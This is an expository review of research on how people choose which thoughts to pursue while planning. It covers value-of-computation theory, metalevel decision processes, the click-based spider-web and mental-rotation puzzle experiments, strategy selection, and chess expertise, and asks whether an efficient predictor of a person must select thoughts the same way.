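# How people choose what to think about next, and whether a system that predicts them must choose the same way

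## Background: choosing which thoughts to think

Planning means working out in the mind what would follow from different courses of action, and then choosing among them. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) notes that N decisions with K options each make K^N possible sequences, so ten decisions with five options each make almost ten million. A person planning a two-week trip considers only a few of the possible itineraries. They might think of a few towns, look into two of them, drop one because the trains are bad, and book. Chess players also consider only a small share of the possible moves. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, it evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three, according to figures cited in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017).

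What determines which thought a person has next, out of all the thoughts they could have? One answer is that quick, shallow pattern recognition selects the thought at each step. A predictor is a system that people judge only by how well it forecasts what a person will answer or do. If a person reaches an answer by selecting a few thoughts out of millions, must an efficient predictor of that person select the same thoughts, or can it reach the answer another way?

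Both questions depend on a distinction between two levels of thinking. An object-level computation is a step of thinking about the problem itself, such as imagining the position after a knight move or the arrival of a night train. Meta-level control is the process that decides which object-level computation to do next and when to stop. The psychologists Nelson and Narens made this distinction for memory in 1990. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes their work using two levels. The object level searches memory for something, such as a name, while the meta-level monitors how close the name seems and decides whether to continue the search.

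### The value of a computation

Thinking takes time and effort, so a theory of which thoughts to have must weigh the benefit of a thought against its price. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by the improvement they promise in the final decision. Good had chess in mind. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a method for controlling game-playing programs. For a single computation c, their value of computation (VOC) is

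VOC(c) = E[value of the best option after c] − value of the best option now − cost of c

where E stands for the average over the results that c might give, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose option A is worth 10 for certain, and option B is worth 4 or 12 with equal chance. B averages 8, so a person who chooses at once takes A and gets 10. Suppose also that one computation would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the person would learn that B is worth 12 and switch to it, and otherwise they would stay with A. The expected result is ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11, so the computation adds 1 and is worth doing if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 1.

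If B is worth either 7 or 9 instead, it still averages 8 and the person is still unsure about it, but neither value would make them switch from A, so the same computation is now worth nothing. Thinking about an uncertain option has value only if some result would change the person's choice.

The value of a thought also depends on the other options available. In an example by Hay and colleagues, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Inspecting either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the value obtained. Inspecting the first option is better if the known option is worth 0, and inspecting the second is better if the known option is worth 1, even though the uncertain options are the same in both cases. To choose perfectly, the process that picks a person's thoughts must therefore take the situation into account rather than give each thought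 a fixed score.

### Thinking as a series of choices

Most plans need more than one thought, and each thought changes which thought would be useful next. The usual model is a metalevel decision process. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) defines its states as beliefs and its actions as computations. Each computation carries a penalty and changes the thinker's beliefs in a way the thinker cannot fully predict. One further action, stopping, ends the process and yields a reward equal to the expected value of the option that looks best at that point. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues) illustrates this with a road trip. The belief is the traveller's estimate of each destination's value, a computation is a closer look at one destination, and stopping means setting off along the route that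 looks best.

A strategy in this model is a rule that gives, for every belief, the next computation or the decision to stop. Its worth is the expected value of the option finally chosen minus the expected cost of all the thinking. The full version of the value of computation also accounts for later thoughts. It is the expected total from doing c now and continuing optimally, minus the expected value of stopping now. When no computation has a positive value, the thinker should act. Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best strategy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example above, perfect information is worth 1, so at a cost of 0.25 per step the best strategy takes at most four steps on average, however finely one divides the problem.

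Looking only one computation ahead is much simpler than solving the whole process, but it can mislead when two computations are useful only together. Suppose A is again worth 10, and B is a journey with two legs, each equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, so that B is worth 8 on average. Checking one leg can raise the estimate of B to at most 10, which only ties with A. The first check therefore has no value by itself, and a traveller who looks only one computation ahead won't make it. But if both legs are checked, B turns out to be worth 12 a quarter of the time, a gain of 2 over A, or 0.5 on average. A sensible traveller checks one leg, and checks the other only if the first is good. This takes one and a half checks on average, so it is worthwhile whenever each check subtracts less than a third of a point from the result.

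Hay and colleagues show that whenever the one-step rule calls for more thinking, so does the best strategy, but the one-step rule often stops too early. It works perfectly when each computation helps less than the one before, but Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, point out that many algorithms begin with a set-up phase that brings no improvement. Still, the rule can be good enough to use. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general" but reported that an Othello program using it soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions.

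### Why control has to be cheap

In principle, solving the metalevel decision process determines what to think next in every situation, but solving it also takes effort. To find the value of checking B in the first example, the thinker has to imagine both answers and the choice that would follow each, which may well be more work than the check. Suppose the check takes effort worth 0.6 and calculating its value takes effort worth 0.5. The total is 1.1, but the check gains only 1. The thinker would have done better to check B without first calculating whether to. The thinker could try to work out beforehand whether that calculation is worthwhile, but this would be another calculation that takes effort, and so on.

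The cost also grows quickly with the size of the problem. Take a map of twelve places, each worth one of four amounts, with half a dozen routes across it. Comparing six routes is easy. But each place is either unexamined or known to have one of four values, so the traveller could be in any of 5^12, or about 244 million, states of belief, and an exact strategy needs an instruction for all of them. (A computer can still do this for small puzzles, and Callaway, Lieder and colleagues did it for theirs. The solution tells a researcher what ideal control would look like, which is a different matter from how anyone's mind produces it.)

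Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing which option to evaluate first under a time limit is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as cases grow. This holds even if each option can be checked only once, with two possible outcomes. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, shows that for a general class of planning problems, exact control of the planning is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. Exact control still takes noticeably more computation than solving the planning problem outright, and the agent must then divide its time between planning and deciding how to plan, which is a new problem of the same kind. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) also argues that the computation used for meta-level evaluations must be counted.

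Philosophers call this the regress problem. One reply, which Thorstad reviews in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, is to judge behaviour by the deliberation behind it. That may settle what counts as rational, but a brain still has to end the regress in practice. It needs a process that runs without first working out whether to run, and the effort this process takes per thought has to be small compared with the benefit of a well-chosen thought.

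A fast learned response meets that description, which makes shallow control plausible, but other methods meet it too. A person might follow a fixed routine, such as considering towns in the order of the guidebook, with no recognition involved. Or a person might think hard about how to think, but only once. Spending ten minutes deciding to plan the trip backwards from the return flight takes a lot of effort, but little per thought if the decision guides the next two hundred. The one-step rule also fits, since it calculates explicitly but needs fairly little computation. The regress rules out exact calculation before every thought, but it does not show which of the less demanding methods people use.

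### Paying in advance

If control has to take little effort when a person uses it, more of the computation can be done earlier, during training, so that a quick learned response can replace it later. This is called amortisation. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of effort, a fresh calculation takes 5 and the learned response takes 1. Each use of the learned response saves 4 units, so the savings equal the effort of training after 250 uses, provided the learned response is about as good as the calculation.

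Callaway, Gul and colleagues tested how well a program can learn to choose its computations. The program scores each candidate by a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as its one-step value, the value of perfect information and the penalty for performing it, and then does the computation with the highest score. It has to learn only the weights. For a problem about when to stop gathering evidence, it tried 500 settings of the weights, with 2,500 practice rounds for each. The resulting rule scored at most 5.19% below the best possible strategy at every penalty for thinking, and on average about 20% above the one-step rule. So in a small problem like this, training can produce control that is nearly optimal and takes little computation. The result is weaker evidence for pattern recognition in particular, because the quantities in the sum must themselves be calculated, and the researchers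 used the theory to choose them.

The same researchers think people do something comparable. They interpret earlier psychological work as showing that people learn to predict the value of a mental operation from features of the task, their current beliefs and the operation itself. A learned response is only as good as the match between the current situation and the ones it was learned in. In an unfamiliar problem, it may lead a person into a useless line of thought with no sign that anything is wrong.

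### The shallow-control claim

The claim is that when a person plans, a fast, learned response to the current situation either picks the next object-level computation or ends the planning. This response takes few serial steps and does not search through the consequences of candidate thoughts. It runs again on the changed situation after each thought, so a chain of reasoning can be long and intricate even though each choice of what to think next is short.

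No single paper seems to state the claim in quite this form. Morris and colleagues (2021) come closest. From nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, they conclude that stored estimates of what has worked in the past bring a few candidate actions to mind, even when past success is irrelevant to the present task, and that people then plan deliberately within this small set. *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2018) also starts from the observation that evaluating every option is typically not feasible. These results concern which options a person starts with. The shallow-control claim also covers every later step of the deliberation and the decision to stop, and evidence about the first step does not necessarily apply to them. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model that covers more of this process. It extends a plan wherever new information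 seems likely to change the choice, and it relies on stored values so that this judgement takes little computation.

Several findings would count against the claim. One is that people pause longer before each thought when the consequences of the candidate thoughts are harder to work out, since a fast response doesn't involve working them out. Another is that people succeed with pairs of computations like the two legs of the journey in a wholly new kind of problem, where practice could not have taught them that the first check is useful. A third is that people immediately and correctly change what they think about when merely told that what they stand to gain or lose has changed. Finding that people select their thoughts well would not count against the claim, because a well-trained response can be both shallow and good.

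People sometimes stop and ask themselves how to approach a problem. A defender of shallow control could classify every such episode as object-level thinking, as one more thought that a quick response selected, but then no observation could count as evidence against the claim. For the claim to be testable, deliberate thinking about what to think about has to count as control, and the question is then how much of the selection happens this way.

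### What makes a predictor efficient

The answer to the second question, about predictors, depends on what "efficient" means. It can refer to how much computation a predictor does for each forecast, how large the model is, or how much training data it needs, and a system can be efficient in one of these respects but not another. Oh and Gobet draw part of this distinction when they separate efficient use of time and effort within a task from efficient use of data in learning across tasks.

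A puzzle with twenty yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 versions, and a person might solve any of them in a few well-chosen steps. A table listing the person's answer to every version can predict each answer with almost no computation and without selecting any thoughts, but it is huge, and someone has to collect more than a million answers to fill it. Process imitation predicts the person by running steps that correspond to the person's own, including the choice of steps. The program can be small if the person's way of selecting thoughts is simple, and it may need few examples, but it repeats the work for every forecast. A trained neural network can fall anywhere between the two, because training may do the work of some of the person's steps in advance and leave others for the network to carry out for each forecast.

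How much the selection of thoughts matters to a predictor also varies from problem to problem. If B is worth 12, a person takes B if they check its value and A if they don't, so a predictor has to predict whether they check. If B is worth 7 or 9, the person takes A either way, and the predictor can ignore what they thought about. Even when B is worth 12, the predictor only needs to know whether the person checked, which it might infer from their past choices without using a process that resembles theirs.

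Writers on AI disagree about how often a system can predict a person's thinking without repeating it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest on getting AI systems to report what they know, includes the suggestion that a system that predicts what a human would believe must do much of the same computation as the human. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay on language models, stresses instead that a mind can predict a person's errors without being prone to them.

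## Two laboratory tasks that record what people choose to think about

The shallow-control claim is about thoughts that other people cannot see. A person's final choice reveals little about those thoughts, because many trains of thought end in the same choice. In one small route-planning puzzle, a player chooses among eight routes but can examine the map beforehand in more than 2.7 billion ways. Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems, but what people say is only indirectly related to the steps they take and is hard to compare with a mathematical model. In one task, researchers therefore made people click for each piece of information they wanted to consider. In the other, researchers let people think in silence, then used reports and reaction times to infer what they had thought about.

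### Clicks in place of thoughts

Callaway, Lieder and colleagues used the click task in four experiments published in 2022. They adapted it from Mouselab, a method Payne and colleagues developed to study how people choose between gambles. The player sees a cartoon spider on a web of 17 grey circles and has to move it three steps. Every circle except the starting one hides −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely. Clicking a circle reveals its number, and the player must then wait three seconds before clicking again. When the player has seen enough, they move the spider with the arrow keys, and they can't click again after the first move.

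The task makes the metalevel decision process visible. The numbers on the screen represent the player's beliefs, a click represents a computation, the wait represents the time that computation takes, and the first press of an arrow key represents the decision to stop. In the first two experiments, players could click only on circles next to the start or to a circle they had already opened, as if imagining the journey one step at a time.

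The researchers computed the best possible way of clicking. Apart from settings for random error, this optimal model has one adjustable number, the cost of a click. They compared it with 48 heuristic models, each of which combines one of three search orders with some, all or none of four shortcuts. Best-first search extends whichever route looks best so far. Depth-first search follows one route to its end before starting another, while breadth-first search opens all the first steps, then all the second steps, and so on. The shortcuts are stopping when a route is good enough, stopping when one route is far enough ahead of the next, dropping bad branches, and ignoring anything beyond a certain depth. The researchers also tested random clicking and the one-step rule, which looks only one click ahead. They judged each model by how well it predicted a player's clicks in puzzles that they had not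 used to fit it.

In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 puzzles. They averaged 4.94 points more per puzzle than random clicking would have earned, and only 0.92 points less than the best anyone could do with the same number of clicks. They mostly searched best-first, meaning they clicked on a route that was at least as promising as any other. They did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

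The optimal model also searches roughly best-first, but less strictly when clicks cost little. When clicks cost a lot, it makes sense to check the leading route and go. When they cost little, only an exceptional route justifies stopping early, and an unexplored route is more likely to turn out exceptional than one that already looks moderately good. As the model predicts, players who clicked more strayed further from best-first search. However, they stopped too early or too late because they gave too little weight to the best route's lead over the runner-up, which has nearly three times as much influence on the optimal model's decision to stop.

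The optimal model gave the best fit for 45 players, some version of best-first search for 41, and another model for the remaining nine. Because best-first search is nearly optimal in this web, the researchers could not tell whether people adapt their search to the problem or always use best-first search.

### Moving the large numbers

The second experiment had 298 participants and used webs with four separate paths of five circles each. In one version, the large gains and losses were only in the first circle of each path. In another, they were only in the last circle, and in a third, the original four values could appear anywhere. The best clicking strategy is close to breadth-first in the first version, depth-first in the second and best-first in the third.

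People adapted their search to where the large numbers were. When the large numbers were at the end, people tended to make their second click on the same path as their first, whatever the first click had revealed. When the large numbers were at the start, they tended to switch paths. When numbers of every size could appear anywhere, they stayed on the same path if the first number was good. Across all four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than any mix of the heuristics in seven of eight environments. The exception was the third version of this experiment, where best-first search predicted them better.

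The version with the large numbers at the end is a harder test of control than it may seem. The last circle of each path holds 20 points with probability 2/3 and −40 with probability 1/3, and every other circle holds 1 or −1. Every path is therefore worth 0 points on average before any clicks. Opening the first circle of a path gains at most half a point on average, because the player finds a 1 half the time and can otherwise take a different path. Opening all five circles gains about 13 points on average, because the player finds the 20 two times in three. If each click deducts one point, opening the whole path still gains about eight points on average, but a player who follows the one-step rule never makes the first click.

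The situation resembles the journey with two legs, in which checking one leg is useful only because the traveller may then check the other. People handled it well, but the one-step rule generally did badly in these experiments, both at earning points and at predicting people. These results rule out the one-step rule, at least as a general account of how people search, although it was one of the methods of control requiring little computation that the regress problem had left open.

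The result is weaker evidence against shallow control because the players had some preparation. They saw ten example webs with the numbers showing, played three practice rounds in which they had to make at least five clicks, enough to reach the end of a path, and answered a quiz question about where the largest rewards could be. After that, a simple learned habit of heading for the places with large numbers would produce much of the right behaviour.

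### A preference for starting at the beginning

In the third experiment, 291 people could open any circle at any time. When the stakes tripled with each step away from the start, from at most 2 points in the first circles to at most 18 in the last, people most often opened a last circle first, which shows that they could plan backwards when it was useful.

When every circle held the same range of values, however, people kept to the order in which the spider would travel. For 92.4% of the circles they opened, they had already opened the preceding circle, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. This made almost no difference to their scores, because searching forwards in that web works nearly as well as the optimal model's strategy.

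The fourth experiment replaced the web with a map of 11 cities. The 93 participants acted as travel agents and looked for a cheap route, typing a city's name to see whether its hotel cost $25, $35, $50 or $100. They again preferred to work forwards. Without an allowance for this preference, breadth-first search predicted their choices better than the optimal model did, but with it, the optimal model predicted them best. People broke the forward order in 7.2% of look-ups, and did so more often when there was more to gain.

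Control that takes little effort would probably produce a default order with occasional exceptions. The researchers' related explanation is that in everyday life people often have to imagine a journey from the start to find out which places they can reach, and that working out what follows from an action is usually easier than working out which action could have led to a result. If so, people bring a habit from ordinary planning into the laboratory and drop it when keeping it would take too much effort.

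### What the clicks leave out

Nothing in the task encourages the forward preference, so it is also the best reason to think that clicks reveal something about silent thought. The researchers also mention that people searched best-first in earlier studies without clicks. But the click task differs from silent thought in ways that matter for the shallow-control claim.

One difference between the task and silent planning is the three-second wait. Players can't click during the wait, so they can use it to work out what to click next without losing any time. In silent planning, choosing the next thought takes time away from thinking it. Deliberate control therefore uses up much less useful time in the task than it usually does, and good control in the task could come from deliberation that people would never bother with in their heads. The models predict which circle a player opens and when the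 player stops, but a fast response and a careful calculation could produce the same clicks.

The screen also keeps every number the player has found, whereas someone planning a holiday in their head may forget the price of the first hotel while considering the third. It displays all the options too, while the traveller has to think of a town before considering it. Morris and colleagues found that stored values strongly affect which options come to mind. The researchers accept that people may plan less well in larger problems, and when they have to remember what they have worked out. Their results are better read as showing how well people can direct their search with the screen's help.

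They also say they can't explain how people come so close to the optimum, which a computer found by calculating over more than four billion possible states of the web. They think it plausible that people learn from experience, but they don't know how people could learn so quickly.

### Puzzle pieces turned in the head

Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, had participants do the thinking in their heads. Participants saw a rectangle with a few blocks missing from the top, and six puzzle pieces that might fill the gap. A piece that fitted earned one point for every block that stuck out above the rectangle, and a piece that didn't fit earned nothing. Two pieces were large and worth 7 points if they fitted, two were medium and worth 5, and two were small and worth 3, with one piece of each size fitting the gap.

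People could see at a glance how large a piece was, and so how much it might be worth. To find out whether it fit, they had to rotate it mentally, which was slow. They could not rotate all the pieces in the five seconds they had to study them, so they had to choose which to think about.

For comparison, the researchers computed the best order in which to think about the pieces, assuming that time could run out at any moment and that the player would then have to pick the better of two pieces chosen at random. In the best order, the player starts with the large pieces and, if mistakes in rotation are likely, checks them twice before moving on to the medium ones.

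Two experiments measured people's thinking in different ways. In the first, 150 people recruited online were asked to click on the pieces they had thought about. They reported 2.66 pieces on average and were more likely to report large ones, although many also reported medium or small ones. Such reports may be unreliable, because people may not know what they thought about, or may name the pieces they feel they should have considered.

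The second measure avoids this problem. After the five seconds, the researchers showed each person two of the pieces and timed how long they took to pick the better one. Someone who has already rotated both pieces can answer quickly, while someone who hasn't must finish rotating them first. Correct choices between the two large pieces took 2.56 seconds on average, and correct choices between the two small ones took 5.20.

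To rule out the possibility that large shapes just attract the eye, the researchers reversed the scoring for another 70 people, so that larger pieces lost more points. These people were faster with the small pieces, at 2.37 seconds against 3.99. In a further test, people saw two new pieces that had not been shown during the five seconds, and they were slower with the large pair. Large pieces are therefore not easier to judge, so the earlier advantage for large pieces must have come from what people had thought about beforehand.

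### Looking for the snake

So far, thinking about the most promising options was best. Ongchoco and colleagues then looked for a problem in which thinking about bad ones would be better. They varied the number of small pieces, one of which would now cost the player points, and the number of pieces on offer at the final choice. If the player can choose from all six pieces, knowing one good piece is enough. If chance will leave only two, and most pieces are small, knowing which piece to avoid becomes more useful.

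The researchers chose a version of the puzzle with two large pieces and four small ones. They told participants that one small piece, called the snake, would not fit and would take 10 points off their score. For half the participants, every small piece was a snake, so anyone who looked for it would find it at once and could go on to the large pieces. For the other half, there was no snake, so a person could keep looking until time ran out.

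In an experiment with 300 people recruited online, those with no snake to find reported a larger share of small pieces. In a timed version with 70 people, everyone had to choose between the two large pieces. People who could find a snake at once took 2.11 seconds, compared with 2.89 for the others. This difference is consistent with the first result and suggests that the faster group had started with the small pieces and turned to the large ones after finding a snake. The evidence is less clear than in the earlier experiments, however, because the faster group chose correctly 63% of the time and the slower group 80%. With so few people, this gap could be due to chance, but some of the faster group may also have been less careful.

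In the last experiment, another 300 people did the ordinary puzzle first and then heard that the next one might contain a snake. People who got the puzzle without a snake thought about large pieces less than they had in the ordinary puzzle. The change was incomplete, and those who had concentrated most on large pieces in the first puzzle also tended to do so in the second, with correlations of about 0.3 in both groups. Either their first way of thinking persisted, or some people are more inclined than others to think about good options.

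### Quick looks, changeable aims

Some of these results closely fit shallow control. People judged the likely value of a piece at a glance, from its size, and used that judgement to direct a much slower mental operation. They considered a piece about every two seconds, which leaves little time to weigh whether to consider it. Ongchoco and colleagues argue that such weighing would almost never make sense, since a person could rotate the piece in the time it takes to consider the pros and cons of rotating it. The snake experiments are also evidence about later steps of thinking, not only the first, because what people did next seems to have depended on what they had just found.

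People changed their aim after a few sentences of instruction, although they had presumably never practised avoiding snakes among puzzle pieces or preferring small pieces to large ones. Such immediate, correct changes are among the findings that would count against shallow control, because they suggest that people can work out from a description of a problem what would be worth thinking about.

The researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that people may respond to cues that usually indicate when bad options deserve attention. This response may be innate or learned over many earlier decisions. A warning about a piece that deducts 10 points is a strong cue. Someone who always looks for the danger first would behave as the participants did, even without understanding why it was useful here.

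The two explanations lead to different predictions for a version of the task that the researchers computed but did not give to people. In this version, players know they can choose from all six pieces, so the best plan is to ignore the snake and think about the large pieces. People who understand the problem should do that, while people who respond to the warning should keep looking for the snake.

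People may also have decided what to look for before the five seconds began. They had already read the instructions and answered practice questions, so they may have carefully formed a plan such as "find the snake first" and then only carried it out. In that case, fast responses could still select each piece, but a slower, deliberate process would have set the aim.

Morris and colleagues found much less flexibility. When they asked people which food they would least like for dinner, people still tended to think first of foods they liked. Ongchoco and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast. People have stored values for foods but none for new puzzle pieces. Foods also have to come to mind, while the puzzle pieces were all on the screen and people only had to choose which to examine. A rigid process may bring options to mind, and a more flexible one may decide which to think through.

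### Learning when to stop

If people do not calculate the value of each thought, they may learn by trial and error to control their thinking well. He, Jain and Lieder (2022) studied this possibility in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* They used the spider's web again, but replaced the wait with a fee of either 1 or 5 points for each click. The hidden numbers ranged either from −6 to 6 or from −1,000 to 100. They gave 208 people minimal instructions and had each of them play 35 rounds with one combination of fee and number range.

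As the rounds went on, people who faced large numbers clicked more and people who faced small numbers clicked less. Over all rounds, those with large numbers averaged between five and six clicks whatever the fee, while those with small numbers averaged 2.59 clicks at the low fee and 0.64 at the high one. This is sensible because, with small numbers, a first click improves the expected result by 2 points, which is more than the low fee of 1 point but less than the high fee of 5. With large numbers, the wrong path can lose 1,000 points, so even the high fee hardly matters.

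The gradual change is evidence of learning, since people who had worked out the right amount of planning from the instructions could have used it from the first round. The analysis leaves out 15 people who never clicked. The researchers assumed they were not planning, but never clicking was a good policy for anyone in the group with small numbers and a high fee.

He and colleagues then compared eight models of how this learning might work. All of them score a possible click by a weighted sum of 52 features, such as whether the circle lies on the most promising path or whether the player has already found a positive number. In some models, the learner estimates how much each click is worth. In others, the learner adjusts the weights directly, without this estimate, so that clicks that led to good results after fees become more likely. Models of this second kind fit best for 137 of the 193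 people in the analysis. For most people, the researchers found no sign of a separate stage in which they decide whether to continue before picking a click.

This looks like shallow control, along with the training that produces it. Experience adjusts the weights, and the current situation then triggers a click or a stop. But every model in the comparison has this form, so the result can't show that people learn this way rather than by noticing that clicks waste money and deciding to make fewer. The researchers also fitted the models to the number of clicks in each round, not to which circles people chose. And some of the features, such as the uncertainty along each path, take more than a glance to compute.

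### Choosing a whole method at once

A person who has learned several ways of solving a problem can settle many thoughts with one choice. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, proposed that people choose among methods by predicting how well each would work on the problem at hand. In their model, the value of a method is

value = expected reward − (value of a unit of time × expected time taken)

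Suppose a careful method earns 9 points in 30 seconds and a rough one earns 6 points in 5 seconds. If each second subtracts 0.05 points, the careful method nets 7.5 points and the rough one 5.75. At 0.2 points per second, the careful method nets 3 and the rough one 5.

Psychologists in the 1970s proposed that people make this comparison explicitly. Others abandoned the idea because a full analysis would usually take longer than using the most accurate method, and because reasoning about how to reason leads to a regress. They turned to models in which people learn which method works best on average, or for a type of problem. Lieder and Griffiths kept the comparison but reduced the computation it requires. In their model, a person learns to predict each method's reward and time from easily seen features of the problem. They suggest that a small neural network could make the prediction in a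 single forward pass, one run from input to output, and that the brain could then pick the best method within a fraction of a second. Of the studies in this group, theirs describes most explicitly how shallow control might work, although they did not measure it in the brain.

Researchers tested the model by teaching 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for lists that are short or nearly in order, but very slow for long lists in reverse order. Merge sort takes about the same time whatever the order. After 11 practice lists, people said which method they would use for each of a series of new lists. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long reversed lists but only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order. The long lists had 49 to 64 numbers, and nobody had practised on more than 32, so people were generalising from shorter lists.

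Overall, 83% of participants matched the method to the list, compared with 70.5% in simulations of the model and 59% for the best of the older theories. Participants may have done better than the model because they could also reason about how the methods work. Someone who has just carried out cocktail sort on a reversed list knows why it is slow, and can reason that a longer list will take much longer to sort. The procedure did not prevent such reasoning.

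Two more experiments concern how much people think. In the first, 100 people faced gambles in which quick choices earned the most per minute. The share of gambles in which they examined the possible payoffs fell from 37% at the start to 19% at the end, and they earned more per second without earning less per decision. In the second, people got used to rich rewards before small gambles became the only way to gain anything. They slowed from about 13 decisions a minute to 8 and learned which gambles to think about, looking up more information about those that were worth the effort and slightly less about those that could only lose.

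Repeated feedback is not always necessary, however. In a 1988 experiment by Payne and colleagues, people received no feedback on their choices, yet they switched between careful and rough methods from one gamble to the next, depending on the time limit and on how evenly probability was spread over the outcomes. Lieder and Griffiths reproduced this with their model by first giving it experience with many similar gambles. They propose that people already have such experience, which is plausible for choices about money but less so for choices about snakes among puzzle pieces.

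### A patchwork of skills

These accounts of learning describe a general mechanism that adjusts control through reward. Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, argue by contrast that meta-reasoning, or thinking about one's own reasoning, is a patchwork of strategies for managing oneself, some learned individually and some from one's culture. Together these strategies do roughly what a system built for monitoring and controlling thought would do. *Metacognition*, an overview from the same year, adds that in their account the ability to understand other minds, which evolved for social life, also helps people keep track of their own minds and guide their reasoning.

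Both views can accept that people learn from results, but they differ over what else people learn from. A teacher may tell a pupil that it helps to estimate an answer before calculating it, or to work backwards from what has to be proved. The pupil then has a new way of directing their thoughts before it has led to any reward, and will probably have to apply it deliberately at first. After enough practice it may become a habit that a certain kind of problem triggers, so the same rule can be deliberate control in a beginner and shallow control in an expert.

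In the sorting experiment, people were taught two methods and learned from using them how long each one took. The snake experiments rely even more on instruction. They fit the idea of a patchwork of strategies well, because "look for the worst case first" is the sort of advice people give each other. A patchwork would also explain why a person can be flexible with puzzle pieces but rigid about dinner, since a strategy learned for one purpose may not be available for another.

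If rewards gradually adjust a set of weights, a long record of a person's past choices should predict the next one well. But if people also pick up strategies from others, a single conversation can change what they think about, and predictions based only on the earlier record won't reflect that change.

An experiment could separate deliberate strategies from automatic ones by having people remember a string of digits while they study the puzzle pieces. This should impair deliberate control but not a fast learned response. People who follow the warning about the snake deliberately would then go back to starting with the large pieces, while people who respond to it automatically would still start with the small ones.

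## Chess and four-in-a-row players: candidate moves, depth and time

People learned the spider's web and the snake puzzle in minutes, so those experiments tell us little about how years of practice change what a person thinks about. Psychologists have usually studied that question in chess, where some people play for decades and ratings measure their skill. If pattern recognition determines the next thought, experienced players should notice different things at a glance than beginners do, and so examine different moves.

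### What masters see in five seconds

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which he asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move in a given position. He proposed that strong players build a tree of possible continuations and go over it repeatedly, a little deeper each time. But as Kuperwajs and colleagues recount, the spoken reports showed no difference between stronger and weaker players. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations. The best players stood out for how soon they reached the good moves. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

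The weaker players in this comparison were still very good, so the reports don't show whether beginners search less. The reports also contain only what players put into words, so they omit any moves a master rejects without noticing.

De Groot then tested players' memory. He showed them a position from an unfamiliar master game, with about 25 pieces, for 2 to 10 seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters placed about 93% of the pieces correctly, while players one class below them placed about 72%. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, point out that better general memory cannot explain this gap. They had a master, an advanced player and a beginner copy positions from one board to another, and also rebuild positions from memory after seeing them for five seconds. Most of the master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were scrambled.

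Chase and Simon (1973) concluded that strong players remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. They treated a pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the boundary between chunks. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) confirmed this boundary with new players, although its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. Experts remembered more pieces than about seven separate chunks could hold. Gobet and Simon therefore added templates to the theory, which are larger stored patterns whose details a player can adjust to fit the position.

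All of this concerns what a player sees rather than what the player decides to examine. In another text from 1973, Chase and Simon connected the two. They proposed that when a master imagines a move, the changed position passes through the same perceptual system as a real one. The master then recognises new patterns, which suggest new moves, and the search continues. This is close to the shallow-control claim because the master chooses every step by recognition, not only the first, but the proposal doesn't explain how the player decides to stop.

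The memory tests do not test this hypothesis, because a player could recognise every group of pieces on the board and still deliberate slowly about which move to look into. Eye movements are more relevant evidence. In the first five seconds, masters look at the important squares more often than novices do, and players report doing very little search in that time. So recognition seems to guide attention early on. It is harder to find out whether it also guides the fifth or tenth imagined move, because researchers cannot track a player's eyes over an imagined position.

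### A model that counts patterns and looks ahead

Kuperwajs and colleagues say that nobody has yet produced a detailed model of how a person plans in chess. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can play it well from memory alone.

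The researchers' model first needs a quick way to judge a position. It counts a few patterns: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row, where there is room to complete the line. It also gives credit for pieces near the centre. The value of a position for black is then

value = Σ (weight × black's count) − Σ (weight × white's count) + random noise

where Σ means adding up over the patterns. The model gives extra weight to the patterns of the player whose turn it is, because that player can complete a three at once, while the other player has to wait and may face a block.

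The model occasionally chooses a move at random. Otherwise, it ignores some patterns at particular places on the board until it has moved. It first scores the position after every legal move and prunes any move whose score falls too far below the best. It then goes to the end of the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, adds the possible next moves there, scores and prunes them, and uses the result to update the scores of the earlier positions. After each round, there is a fixed probability that it stops searching and plays the move that now looks best.

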